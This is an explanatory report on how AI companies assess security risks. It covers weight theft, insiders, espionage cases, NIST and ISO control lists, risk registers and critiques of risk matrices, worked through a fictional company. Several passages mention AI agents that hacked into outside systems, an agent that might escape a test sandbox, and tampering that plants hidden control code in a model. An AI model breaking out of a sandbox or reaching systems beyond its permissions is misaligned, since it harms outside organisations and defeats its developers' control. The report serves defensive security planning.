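# Security risk assessment in AI companies: how risks are found, ranked and turned into tasks

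## What a security risk assessment is and what an AI company must protect

A security risk assessment is a structured study of what someone could steal, sabotage or misuse in an organisation, who might try, and what the organisation should do about it first. Hospitals, banks and armies carry out these assessments, as do companies that develop advanced AI systems. A leading AI model has no close parallel among the assets of other organisations, because it costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet anyone who copies the right files can run it. An assessment produces a ranked list of risks with a decision on each, which someone must then carry out.

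### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary of security risk assessment is older than AI. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small clinic takes a laptop home on the train every evening, with patient records on the disk. The records are an asset, which means that their theft, alteration or loss would cause harm. A threat is whoever or whatever could cause that harm, in this case a thief on the train. A vulnerability is a weakness the thief could exploit, such as an unencrypted disk, which anyone holding the laptop can read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm".

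A control is a technical, physical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. If the clinic encrypts the laptop's disk, the laptop is just as likely to be lost or stolen, but a thief can't read the records without the password. The risk that remains once controls are in place is called residual risk. The clinic can still lose a laptop, and a thief could read the records if the bookkeeper had taped the password under the keyboard. Reducing a risk, as encryption does, is one kind of risk treatment. The clinic could also avoid the risk by keeping records off the laptop, transfer part of it by buying insurance (which covers financial losses but doesn't make the records private again), or accept it.

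A systematic security risk assessment needs a full inventory, because people worry about laptops without being prompted but can't rank a risk to a backup disk they have forgotten. The assessors also state their method, so that a colleague with the same facts would reach roughly the same ranking and a critic can see where to object. They cover every department and supplier, because an attacker could get in through any of them. "Security is fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", according to the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the public list of safety goals kept by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

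Assessors repeat the exercise because the organisation changes. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of datacentres and for platform security because it judged that both mattered more as its own datacentre construction ramped up. Before construction began, even a careful assessor might have had little reason to look at these areas.

### The assessment cycle

The company first decides which offices, systems, subsidiaries and suppliers the assessment will cover. This choice of scope matters because nothing outside it gets ranked. The assessors then list the assets and record where each one is kept and who can access it. To find the risks, they ask who would want each asset and how they could get it, which is called threat modelling. They also use interviews, records of past incidents and penetration tests, in which the company authorises experts to attack its own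 systems.

Then they rank what they have found, since no company has the staff to deal with everything at once. Managers choose a treatment for each risk and record it in the risk register, which lists the organisation's identified risks with a rating, an owner and a treatment for each. A treatment that requires work becomes a task with a person responsible, a deadline and a test of completion. For example, the clinic's task "encrypt the laptops" is finished when a technician has moved a disk to another machine and confirmed that it can't be read there. After the checks, the cycle starts again on a fixed date, or sooner if the company has an incident, a new product or a new supplier.

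Few people dispute this sequence, but people do disagree about how to find and rank the risks. These disagreements are sharper for AI companies because of what those companies own.

### What an AI company owns

The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, usually come first in the inventory. Anyone who has them can run the model. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, argued in a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that weights deserve special attention because they combine the results of costly computing, data collection and processing, and improvements in algorithms. A thief gets all of this at once and can in some cases use the full model at "a tiny fraction of the cost of training it".

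A company also cannot recall stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues make this point about weights that developers publish deliberately, and it applies equally to theft. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Thieves could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and they would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that restrains a legitimate developer. An assessor who counts only the company's own losses will therefore tend to rank weight theft too low.

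However, a stolen model loses value with time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best models with public weights on prominent benchmarks, so someone who steals an old model may gain little over downloading a free one.

An AI company must also protect its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company generally cannot isolate these insights as a single digital object. They are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A company can keep model weights on a few guarded machines, but it cannot confine insights in the same way because its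 researchers need to discuss them every day.

Training code and training data overlap with the insights, since the code records how the company builds its models. Computing clusters are valuable because other people would like to use the chips for their own purposes and because the weights sit on those machines during training. An AI company protects customer data much as any online business would. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) added an item few software firms would list, the backlog of thousands of new vulnerabilities held by companies whose models are good at finding software flaws. This backlog makes those companies even more attractive targets.

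An AI company must also protect the integrity of training. Someone who tampers with a model during development changes how it will behave, for instance by inserting hidden code that lets them control it later. The company still has the model's weights and may not know that anything is wrong with them. Anthropic lists sabotage and manipulation of its models alongside theft. It now digitally signs its internal traffic of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and reported in October 2026 that the signatures had caught one rare, harmless glitch.

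### Where the threats come from

Criminals mostly want money, and computing is worth money even to those with no interest in a model's weights. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it logged more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most came from people scouting for models, trying stolen access keys or looking for exposed configuration files. One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an automated attack. The hijacked model was supposed to plan and run the attack for up to 100,000 steps, at its owner's expense.

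States have more patience and larger budgets. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes and puts a state's top-priority operations in the highest. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing because the leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available to outsiders, so a state that wanted to know what the model could do would have to steal it.

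Some of the methods states use to spy are simple. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced the indictment of a Russian national whose handlers had allegedly told him to sit in a coffee shop near a Palo Alto technology and defence company and photograph employees' laptop screens, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). The company supports Ukraine and is not an AI laboratory, but people who work on AI also use laptops in coffee shops, where their screens could be photographed in the same way.

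Insiders already have access that outsiders must first gain. Senators who wrote to AI firms in April 2026 asked Amazon how it vets and monitors people in privileged roles, and how many Chinese nationals at the company can access model weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Nationality is a crude guide to insider risk, and courts have found it hard to establish whom an insider was working for. In August 2026 a federal judge threw out the espionage part of former Google engineer Linwei Ding's conviction but let the part for stealing AI trade secrets stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found the evidence too weak to prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google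 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

A case at OpenAI raises the same doubt about motive. On September 30, 2026, the company's staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of OpenAI's engineers nine days later, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026).

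In November prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). They said dozens were recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations, and that many touched on possible trade secrets. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and the indictment charges him only with intercepting conversations. If the prosecutors are right, OpenAI could have lost important information even if its statement is accurate, because spoken plans and methods are not weights, source code or customer data.

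Suppliers matter less as potential attackers than as ways for other attackers to get in. An AI company depends on cloud providers, chip makers, outside testing firms and the volunteers who maintain free software, and someone who breaks into any of them may gain a way into the company. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains would take years.

The newest threat comes from the company's own product. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, hold passwords and permissions much as employees do. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had hacked into outside systems, and Anthropic now plans to search its development records for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)".

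### The public record on stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. But in a Reuters report from about the start of October 2026, published in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper wrote that few cases have come to light in which malicious actors allegedly stole weights. She gave no example with that remark. The report covers letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights illegally. The public count of thefts is probably unreliable if Khanna has to ask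 the companies for this data.

There are other reasons to take little comfort from it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. In an exchange published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House hearing that the United States could not safeguard its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them. That is one witness's opinion, but Bengio and colleagues cite research that also suggests AI datacentres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

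Rivals may also have had an easier option than theft. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which, as The Next Web explains, requires neither stolen weights nor a break-in. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models by similar methods. The committee is promoting a policy, and the share is hard to verify. Still, a competitor who can get part of a model's value by posing as a customer has less need to steal the model itself. The short list of known thefts could therefore reflect good defences, weak motives, an easier alternative or thefts that nobody knows about, so an assessor cannot use it to estimate how many thefts happen each year.

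### An invented company with five risks

Larkfield is a fictional company of about 500 people. It trains frontier models (models at least as capable as any others at the time) on a rented cluster and sells access to them over the internet. An outside firm tests its AI agents before release. Its engineers build on hundreds of free software packages maintained by strangers. Larkfield's assessors have visited every department and compiled a long list, and most of the argument is about five of its entries.

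| | What could happen | Asset at stake | Source of the threat | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A researcher with standing access copies the weights | Weights | Insider | Permission to reach the weights at any time, without a fresh request |
| R2 | An outsider enters the training cluster with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw | Cluster, and the weights and code on it | Criminals or a state | Passwords that suffice on their own; slow updates |
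| R3 | An AI agent under test at the outside firm reaches real systems | Other organisations' systems; Larkfield's legal position and good name | The company's own agent, by way of a supplier | A sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with a route out |
| R4 | A tampered software package enters the build | Integrity of training; code | A supplier, or someone who has broken into one | Engineers install updates without checking them |
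| R5 | Algorithmic insights leak through conversation and screens | Algorithmic insights | Insiders, rivals or a state | Many people know complete methods and discuss them in open rooms |

The five risks are hard to compare. R2 could happen to any company with a network, and security teams everywhere have dealt with it, whereas R1 has almost no public history. R3 would first harm people with no connection to Larkfield. R4 might stay hidden for months because everything would still appear to be in place, and R5 may never produce an event that could trigger an alarm.

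The risks also overlap. An intruder who enters by R2 or R4 may copy the same weights as the researcher in R1, so an assessor who treats the risks as separate and adds them up will count some of the harm twice. Larkfield's security team can start serious work on perhaps two of the risks this quarter, and its members disagree about which two.

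## The case for starting from a list of controls

Some members of Larkfield's security team would put off the argument about which two risks to tackle. They think the company should take an established list of controls, find out which ones it lacks and put those in place before it estimates anything.

Supporters of starting from a list of controls argue that most intruders exploit weaknesses defenders already know about, such as stolen passwords, unpatched software and badly configured servers, because finding a new weakness takes more work. Most visitors to Symantec's decoy AI service fit this pattern. Security teams have had decades to work out what stops such attackers, and estimating the likelihood of a break-in rarely changes which controls a company needs. Larkfield should require a second proof of identity at login whether an outsider has a 5% or a 20% chance of entering its cluster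 with a stolen password this year.

A list of controls also helps where there is no history to estimate likelihood from. Nobody knows how often researchers at AI companies copy model weights, but Larkfield can check in an afternoon whether one researcher could do it alone.

The claim about known weaknesses is biased, though, because investigators can only count intrusions that somebody noticed and traced to a cause. They might miss a state that carefully used an undiscovered flaw. The claim is therefore more reliable for attacks by criminals than for attacks by the most capable states.

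### How a gap analysis works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a list that any organisation can use, the *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (NIST, 2024). It divides security into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These break down into 22 categories and then into individual outcomes. Each outcome describes a result and leaves the company to decide how to achieve it. To achieve outcome PR.AA-05, for example, a company sets out access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, gives people only the access they need and divides sensitive duties between more than one person.

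In a *Quick-Start Guide* to the framework, NIST (2024) describes the comparison in five steps. First, the company decides what to cover, such as the whole organisation or only its training cluster. Second, it gathers its policies, legal requirements and existing practices. Third, it writes a current profile of how far it achieves each outcome today, and a target profile of what it wants to achieve and how much each outcome matters. Fourth, it compares the profiles to find the gaps and turns them into an action plan that gives every item a priority, an owner, a deadline and resources. Fifth, it carries out the plan and updates the profiles.

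The current profile is only useful if the company fills it in honestly. The imaginary organisation in NIST's sample entry has a written policy on how staff should configure computers, but staff don't consistently follow the process, and unauthorised changes may go unnoticed. An assessor who only looked for a policy would pass the organisation, but it rates itself 3 out of 5. Its target is to monitor every system continuously and automatically open a ticket whenever one departs from the standard configuration.

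An outcome is too general to hand to an engineer, so the company then looks up specific controls. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls in 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk management. Two entries apply directly to R1, the researcher who copies the weights. Under AC-5, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a company identifies the duties that different people should hold, and makes sure that whoever administers access doesn't also administer the audit records. Under AC-3(2), according to G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, two authorised people must approve certain actions, which the company specifies. Larkfield could satisfy the wording by specifying only the deletion of backups, but that wouldn't protect the weights.

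ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, uses its list later in the process. A company first assesses its risks and chooses controls, then checks them against the 93 controls in the standard's annex to see whether it has overlooked any. In a Statement of Applicability, it records why it included each control, whether the control is in place, and why it left out any control in the annex. Larkfield might leave out the control on outsourced software development because it doesn't outsource any. People who want to close gaps before estimating any risks therefore rely on the list more than ISO 27001 does.

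This is how one control would look at each stage at Larkfield:

| Stage | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Framework outcome | PR.AA-05: permissions follow least privilege and separation of duties |
| Current profile | Forty researchers have standing access to the weights. A policy forbids copying, but any of them could do it alone. Rating: 2 out of 5 |
| Target profile | Nobody can copy weights out of the training cluster alone. Priority: high |
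| Gap | No technical barrier stops a copy by one person |
| SP 800-53 | AC-5, and AC-3(2) with the blank filled in as "copying model weights to any machine outside the training cluster" |
| Statement of Applicability | ISO control 5.3, segregation of duties. Included because of R1; partly in place |
| Action plan | Block every such copy until a second person approves it. Priority: high. Owner: head of infrastructure. Deadline: end of the quarter. Resources: two engineers |

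NIST's fields for an action plan don't include a test of completion, so Larkfield adds one. A researcher without approval will try to copy a dummy file that the system treats as weights, and the system must block the copy. The control has weaknesses even when it works. Two people could collude, so G5 Cybersecurity's copy of the entry includes advice to consider rotating the approvers. Waiting for a second approval could also be dangerous in an emergency.

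The lists also don't match exactly. NIST publishes tables that link SP 800-53 to ISO 27001 but warns readers not to assume that linked controls are equivalent. A company with an ISO 27001 certificate may therefore not meet every control in the NIST catalogue.

### Lists for AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices is a list written by the AI industry for its own use. The Forum, whose members are AI companies, drew on those companies' publications and on discussions with their security experts. The brief's principles include defence in depth, which means layering controls so that the failure of one doesn't let an attacker in, and least privilege, which means giving people and programs only the access they need for their work.

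The list also includes quorum-based access and separation of duties, which are easy to confuse. Quorum-based access requires two or more administrators to cooperate on a critical task, as with the second approval Larkfield requires for copying weights. Separation of duties divides related tasks among different people, so that the engineer who grants access to the weights can't also edit the record of who used that access.

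The Forum also recommends an established general list, the CIS Critical Security Controls, as an example of a minimum baseline. It says its recommendations draw heavily on existing cybersecurity and may not suit every firm in every situation. The recommendations don't limit how many people can access the weights. Two companies could both claim to practise least privilege even if five people can access the weights at one and 500 at the other, so an outsider learns little from hearing that a company follows the Forum's practices.

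NIST's own AI versions are unfinished. In a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) propose a priority for each of the framework's outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For securing AI systems, they give access permissions priority 1 and advise companies to grant AI agents only the permissions their role requires. They give physical access priority 3 and note that standard practices apply.

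Larkfield should be wary of that 3 because Megas and colleagues wrote for any organisation that uses AI, including restaurants that forecast demand. Few restaurants hold information that a state would send an intruder to copy. An AI company has more reason to worry about such intruders, as the recorder in OpenAI's conference room suggests.

NIST stopped taking comments on the draft in January 2026 and held three working sessions on it that spring. In mid-November, NIST was still reviewing the comments, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*. The project's new name follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

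The agency is also preparing overlays, which are versions of SP 800-53 tailored to particular kinds of system. It plans five, including one for AI developers. NIST had hoped to publish a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page still offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, so for now a company like Larkfield has to do the tailoring itself.

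### Three ways to look for gaps

As early as 2023, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that frontier AI had no equivalent of SP 800-53, a catalogue of about 1,000 detailed cybersecurity controls. Their paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, also described three ways a developer could search for gaps.

In a functional review, the company goes through the activities that any organisation must perform, such as governance and protection against insiders, and checks whether each achieves the necessary outcomes. NIST's framework works this way. The approach suits protections that apply across the company and help against both known and unknown threats. However, Ee and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell which activities matter most or how well they cover the threats. At Larkfield, a functional review would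 find the standing access behind R1.

A lifecycle review follows the model from design and training to release and monitoring, and identifies what each stage needs. It encourages developers to deal with security early, when changes are easier. Larkfield would probably find R4 when it reached the build, where engineers install unchecked packages, and R3 when it reached testing. But it could overlook matters that belong to no single stage, such as how managers handle warnings about a colleague.

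In a threat-based review, the company takes a catalogue of attackers' techniques and asks which ones it could stop. This would find the weak passwords in R2 but might miss R3, because it covers only adversaries, and Larkfield's assessors may not think of their own agent as one.

Ee and colleagues applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found gaps in governance, in pre-release reviews that depended on the results of risk assessments, and in post-release monitoring and incident response. They recommend that developers start with the functional approach because its guidance is the most detailed. This practical reason doesn't show that the approach finds more of the important gaps.

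*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) has since added to that guidance. It sets out minimum practices for developers of large models, based on NIST's separate framework for AI risks. These include setting limits on unacceptable risk and tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure. A developer that tracks such risks will have entries in its register for which no list contains a control.

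### Whether the controls prevent breaches

Insurers are in a good position to test lists of controls because they ask applicants which controls they have and later see which customers make a claim. If customers with a certain control claim less often, that is some evidence that the control works, but the comparison can be misleading.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and half of them require a second proof of identity at login. Suppose also that a company's yearly chance of a claim is 2% if it has a dedicated security team and 10% if it doesn't, regardless of its login requirements. If 400 of the 500 companies that require the second proof have a security team, that group would average 18 claims a year. If only 100 of the other 500 have one, they would average 42. The second proof would appear to cut claims by more than half, even though it has no effect in this example.

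An insurer can reduce this problem by comparing companies of similar size, industry and security spending. But applicants describe their own controls and have a reason to overstate them, since a good answer may lower the premium. Companies may also adopt a control because they have just had a breach, which would make the control look less effective than it is.

The bigger difficulty for an AI company is that claims data cover only losses that a customer noticed and was insured against. If someone copied model weights unnoticed, there might be no claim. Claims data could therefore give Larkfield some confidence in its defences against R2, but they provide almost no information about R1 or R5.

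### Threats that nobody has listed

Critics of this approach say a completed list shows compliance, and an attacker will look for whatever the list left out. NIST partly agrees, saying that its outcomes are "not a checklist of actions to perform" and that its most detailed entries are not exhaustive. A manager under pressure can easily treat the outcomes as a checklist anyway, because a count of closed gaps looks like progress and is simple to report.

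Defenders of lists reply that a list is meant as a minimum. They argue that a company should deal with stolen passwords before it worries about exotic attacks, and that it can add other methods once the basics are in place. They can also point out that a good control can work against an attack nobody foresaw. Open Security Architecture, a volunteer project, links separation of duties to 165 attack techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue. The links record analysts' judgment that the control helps, but don't measure how much. Still, a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights would hinder a dishonest researcher, an intruder using that researcher's account and perhaps someone using a technique that isn't in any catalogue.

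The reply works well for a company with a few gaps but less well for one with sixty. Larkfield can't close all its gaps this quarter, so it has to decide which to close first. NIST provides a column for priorities and says they should reflect the company's objectives, legal duties and responses to risk. To fill in that column, someone has to judge how likely and how harmful each failure would be, which is the estimate that starting from a list was meant to postpone. RAND's security levels avoid some of this difficulty by tying each bundle of controls to a class of attacker.

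### What the list does for Larkfield

R2 suits the method best. The Frontier Model Forum recommends phishing-resistant login checks and quick repair of known flaws, and Larkfield can start on both without further study. R1 comes next, because the second approval is a well-understood control and would also hinder an intruder who got in through R2 or R4 and tried to copy the weights.

For R4, the Forum points to an existing framework for protecting the software supply chain, so Larkfield could stop engineers from installing packages whose origin they haven't verified. That would catch an impostor's package but might miss one from a genuine maintainer who had turned dishonest. For R3, the lists would prompt Larkfield to agree security terms with the outside testing firm, but would be less likely to prompt anyone to ask whether the agent itself might look for a way out of the sandbox.

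The team would therefore spend this quarter on R2 and R1. R5 would come last because the lists offer little to do about it. Labels on documents, staff training and rules about screens can't stop researchers from knowing the methods they work with. The team would still have no idea how much Larkfield stands to lose.

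## The case for scoring risks in a register

Other members of Larkfield's security team want to fill in the priority column first. They would write down each risk, score how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and start with the highest scores, because no company can deal with every risk at once.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) describes this kind of assessment step by step. ISO 27005, the guidance that accompanies ISO 27001, describes a similar process in which a company sets criteria for likelihood, consequences and acceptable risk, then compares each risk with them. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) cover the register itself in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, the main report in NIST's IR 8286 series.

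Supporters like the method partly because it is quick. Larkfield's assessors could score 200 risks in a few days of workshops, while a detailed study of one risk might take weeks. Every department can use the same scales, so managers can compare a risk from the finance office with one from the training cluster. Managers can take part without knowing statistics, because anyone can ask why a risk got a 4. Scoring is also possible with very little data. Larkfield's team may be willing to estimate that a researcher would steal the weights less than once in 20 years, even without historical data.

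A company can score its risks in a register and still fix obvious problems right away. Quinn and colleagues advise companies that are new to risk management not to wait for a finished register before they do so.

### From a threat to a rating

SP 800-30 divides the assessment into six tasks, which R1, the researcher who copies the weights, can illustrate.

The assessors first rate the source of the threat, which means an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, or the range of effects if the source is an accident. Larkfield's forty researchers with standing access all have the capability already, but their intent is much harder to judge.

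Next they describe the event and decide whether it is relevant. A company may consider every possible event or only those that it or its peers have seen. A company that took the second approach would drop R1 before anyone scored it, because there is no confirmed public case of stolen weights.

The third task is to find the vulnerabilities and any conditions that make harm more or less likely, such as the number of people with access. The fourth is to rate how likely someone is to make the attempt and how likely the attempt is to cause harm. For R1, the team might rate the likelihood of an attempt as low and the likelihood of harm from it as very high, because nothing would stop the copy. A sample table in the guide combines these ratings into a moderate overall likelihood.

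The team then rates the impact. NIST includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, so a company that follows the guide must count more than its own losses. The team rates R1's impact as very high. Finally, it uses another sample table to find the overall risk, where a moderate likelihood and a very high impact give a high risk.

NIST leaves companies free to combine the two parts of likelihood in other ways, provided they state the rule. With the same judgments about R1, the choice of rule can change the result:

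| Rule for combining the two parts | Overall likelihood | Rating of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lower of the two | Low | Moderate |
| Use NIST's sample table | Moderate | High |
| Take the higher of the two | Very high | Very high |

A manager who saw only the last column might think that three teams disagreed about Larkfield's researchers.

### What a register entry contains

Quinn and colleagues offer a template with twelve fields. This is how Larkfield could fill it in for R2, the outsider who enters the training cluster:

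| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| ID | R2 |
| Priority | 1 |
| Risk description | A criminal or state group uses a stolen password or an unpatched flaw to enter the training cluster, disrupts training and takes over computing time |
| Risk category | Access control |
| Current likelihood | 4 |
| Current impact | 3 |
| Exposure rating | 12 |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response cost | $400,000 in the first year |
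| Response description | Require a hardware security key at every login; install urgent updates within a week |
| Risk owner | Head of security |
| Status | Open; keys ordered |

Each risk description in the register names a source, an event, a weakness, an asset and a harm. Quinn and colleagues warn against entries such as "I'm worried about floods", which nobody can analyse without knowing what a flood would damage. They also want assessors to include secondary losses, such as customers who leave after a long outage.

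The team scores likelihood and impact with Larkfield's existing controls in mind. After the engineers introduce the security keys, the team scores R2 again to find the residual risk. "Mitigate" is NIST's word for reducing a risk. The risk owner is accountable for keeping the risk within the company's limits, though someone else may do the daily work.

Short entries keep a register readable, so the assumptions and reasoning go into a separate record for each risk. Senior managers then combine the registers from different parts of the company and compare the largest cybersecurity risks with financial and legal ones. This comparison is a large part of the appeal for executives, who have to divide one budget among all these risks.

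### Larkfield's scores

SP 800-30 describes the likelihood of an attack in words, such as an adversary who is "highly likely" to try. Larkfield prefers bands with numbers, so that two assessors who both choose a 2 mean roughly the same thing:

| Score | Likelihood (events per year) | Impact (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01 | Under 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
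| 4 | 0.1 to 1 | 100 to 300 |
| 5 | Above 1 | Above 300 |

The team multiplies the two scores, as many companies do:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2: outsider in the cluster | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| R1: researcher copies the weights | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| R3: agent escapes during outside testing | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The team thinks theft by a researcher is rare but would cost more than $300 million. It expects intrusions into the cluster to be more frequent but less damaging. To avoid counting the same theft under both R1 and R2, it assumes for this score that the intruder doesn't take the weights. R3 gets a 4 for likelihood because agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken into outside systems.

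The team can't agree on scores for R4, the tampered package, or R5, the leak of algorithmic insights, because both could do harm without anyone noticing. If the team leaves their scores blank, sorting the register by score may put both risks at the bottom, below others that matter much less. Larkfield therefore gives each a review date and keeps both on a separate page.

R2 and R1 have the highest scores this quarter, and they are the same pair the team got from the list of controls. But small changes in the estimates would reverse their order. If the team lowered its estimate for R2 from 0.11 events a year to 0.09, R2 would score 3 × 3 = 9 and fall below R1. If it raised R1 from just under 0.05 to just over, R1 would score 15 and go to the top. NIST warns that the placing of borderline risks can significantly affect priorities. The order also depends on how the scores are combined. If Larkfield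 added them instead of multiplying, R1 and R2 would tie at 7.

### Cox's objection

A risk matrix is a grid that turns likelihood and impact into a rating, often with traffic-light colours, where red marks the worst risks. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these matrices in the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, and noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

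One problem is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. Suppose Larkfield expects one kind of break-in 0.12 times a year at a cost of $12 million each time, and another 0.9 times a year at $90 million. Both score 4 × 3 = 12, but multiplying frequency by cost gives average yearly losses of about $1.4 million and $81 million, a more than fiftyfold difference. The top impact band has no upper limit, so losses of $400 million and $40 billion both get a 5. This is a serious weakness for R1, because much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on the public.

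Cox calculated that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks (for example, less than 10%). For the rest, the matrix either gives both risks the same rating or leaves doubt about which is larger.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order, most likely when costlier risks tend to be rarer. For example, suppose a matrix has two bands on each axis, divided at a 50% yearly chance and a cost of $50 million. It rates a risk as high if both values are above their dividing lines, medium if one is, and low if neither is.

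| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost | Matrix rating | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| B | 35% | $40 million | Low | $14 million |
| C | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |

The matrix puts A and C above B, although B's average loss is more than twice theirs. In this example, the probability in percent and the cost in millions of dollars always add up to 75. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are close together, and the matrix rates those balanced risks low. Every low risk in this example has an average loss of at least $12.5 million, which is more than any medium risk has. A manager choosing between a medium risk and a low one would therefore do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time, than by following the matrix, which would always be wrong.

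The example is extreme, but companies do face many small incidents and a few rare disasters. Larkfield's three scored risks fit this pattern, since R1 is both the rarest and the most costly. The scores may put R1 and R2 in the wrong order, depending on where each risk falls within its bands, which the scores don't show.

### What defenders of the matrix can reply

Cox's 10% figure is for randomly chosen pairs of risks, and a company's register isn't a random sample. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through his proof, points out that part of the argument assumes likelihood and impact are independent and evenly spread. But the same post explains that errors are more common when the two are negatively correlated, so this defense of scoring doesn't help a company whose worst risks are also its rarest.

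Better bands would help more. Larkfield's third likelihood band covers a twofold range and its fourth a tenfold range, so one extra point can mean very different increases in likelihood. The UK's National Risk Register has used more regular steps, with each likelihood band covering chances five times as high as the band below. Larkfield could also add a band for losses above $3 billion. These changes would reduce range compression, but different risks within the same band would still get the same score.

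Defenders can also argue that the matrix is as precise as the evidence allows. Cox compares ratings with the true size of each risk, but nobody knows the true size of R1. If Larkfield's experts can't say whether theft by a researcher happens once in 25 years or once in 90, a band that includes both may accurately reflect what they know. Even *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which criticises the method, acknowledges that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data. However, the team could keep the whole range in its calculations instead of replacing it with a score of 2, which doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

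A sensible team also doesn't follow the scores mechanically. NIST recommends looking further at risks with similar ratings. Assessors ask how much harm would be immediate and how much would come later, whether the event could recur, and whether it would set off other risks. The last question raises R2's priority because an intruder in the cluster might go on to copy the weights. This step improves the ranking, but it means the team orders the top two by judgment rather than by score.

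This last reply works best if Larkfield uses the matrix to separate serious risks from trivial ones. A team with 200 entries can safely put off most of those that score 1 or 2, provided nobody has placed a possible disaster in the lowest likelihood band. The matrix is much less reliable for choosing among the top five, which is the choice Larkfield has to make this quarter. Quinn and colleagues strongly urge organisations to use registers, but they also say that "quantitative methods are preferred", while accepting that these aren't always possible. A company can therefore keep its register and replace the scores with quantitative estimates where possible.

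### How people use the scales

Cox takes the scores as given, but people have to choose them. Research by Budescu and colleagues found that people can differ hugely in how they understand verbal descriptions, even with guidelines on what the terms mean, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). So even after a company defines "unlikely", its departments may interpret it differently.

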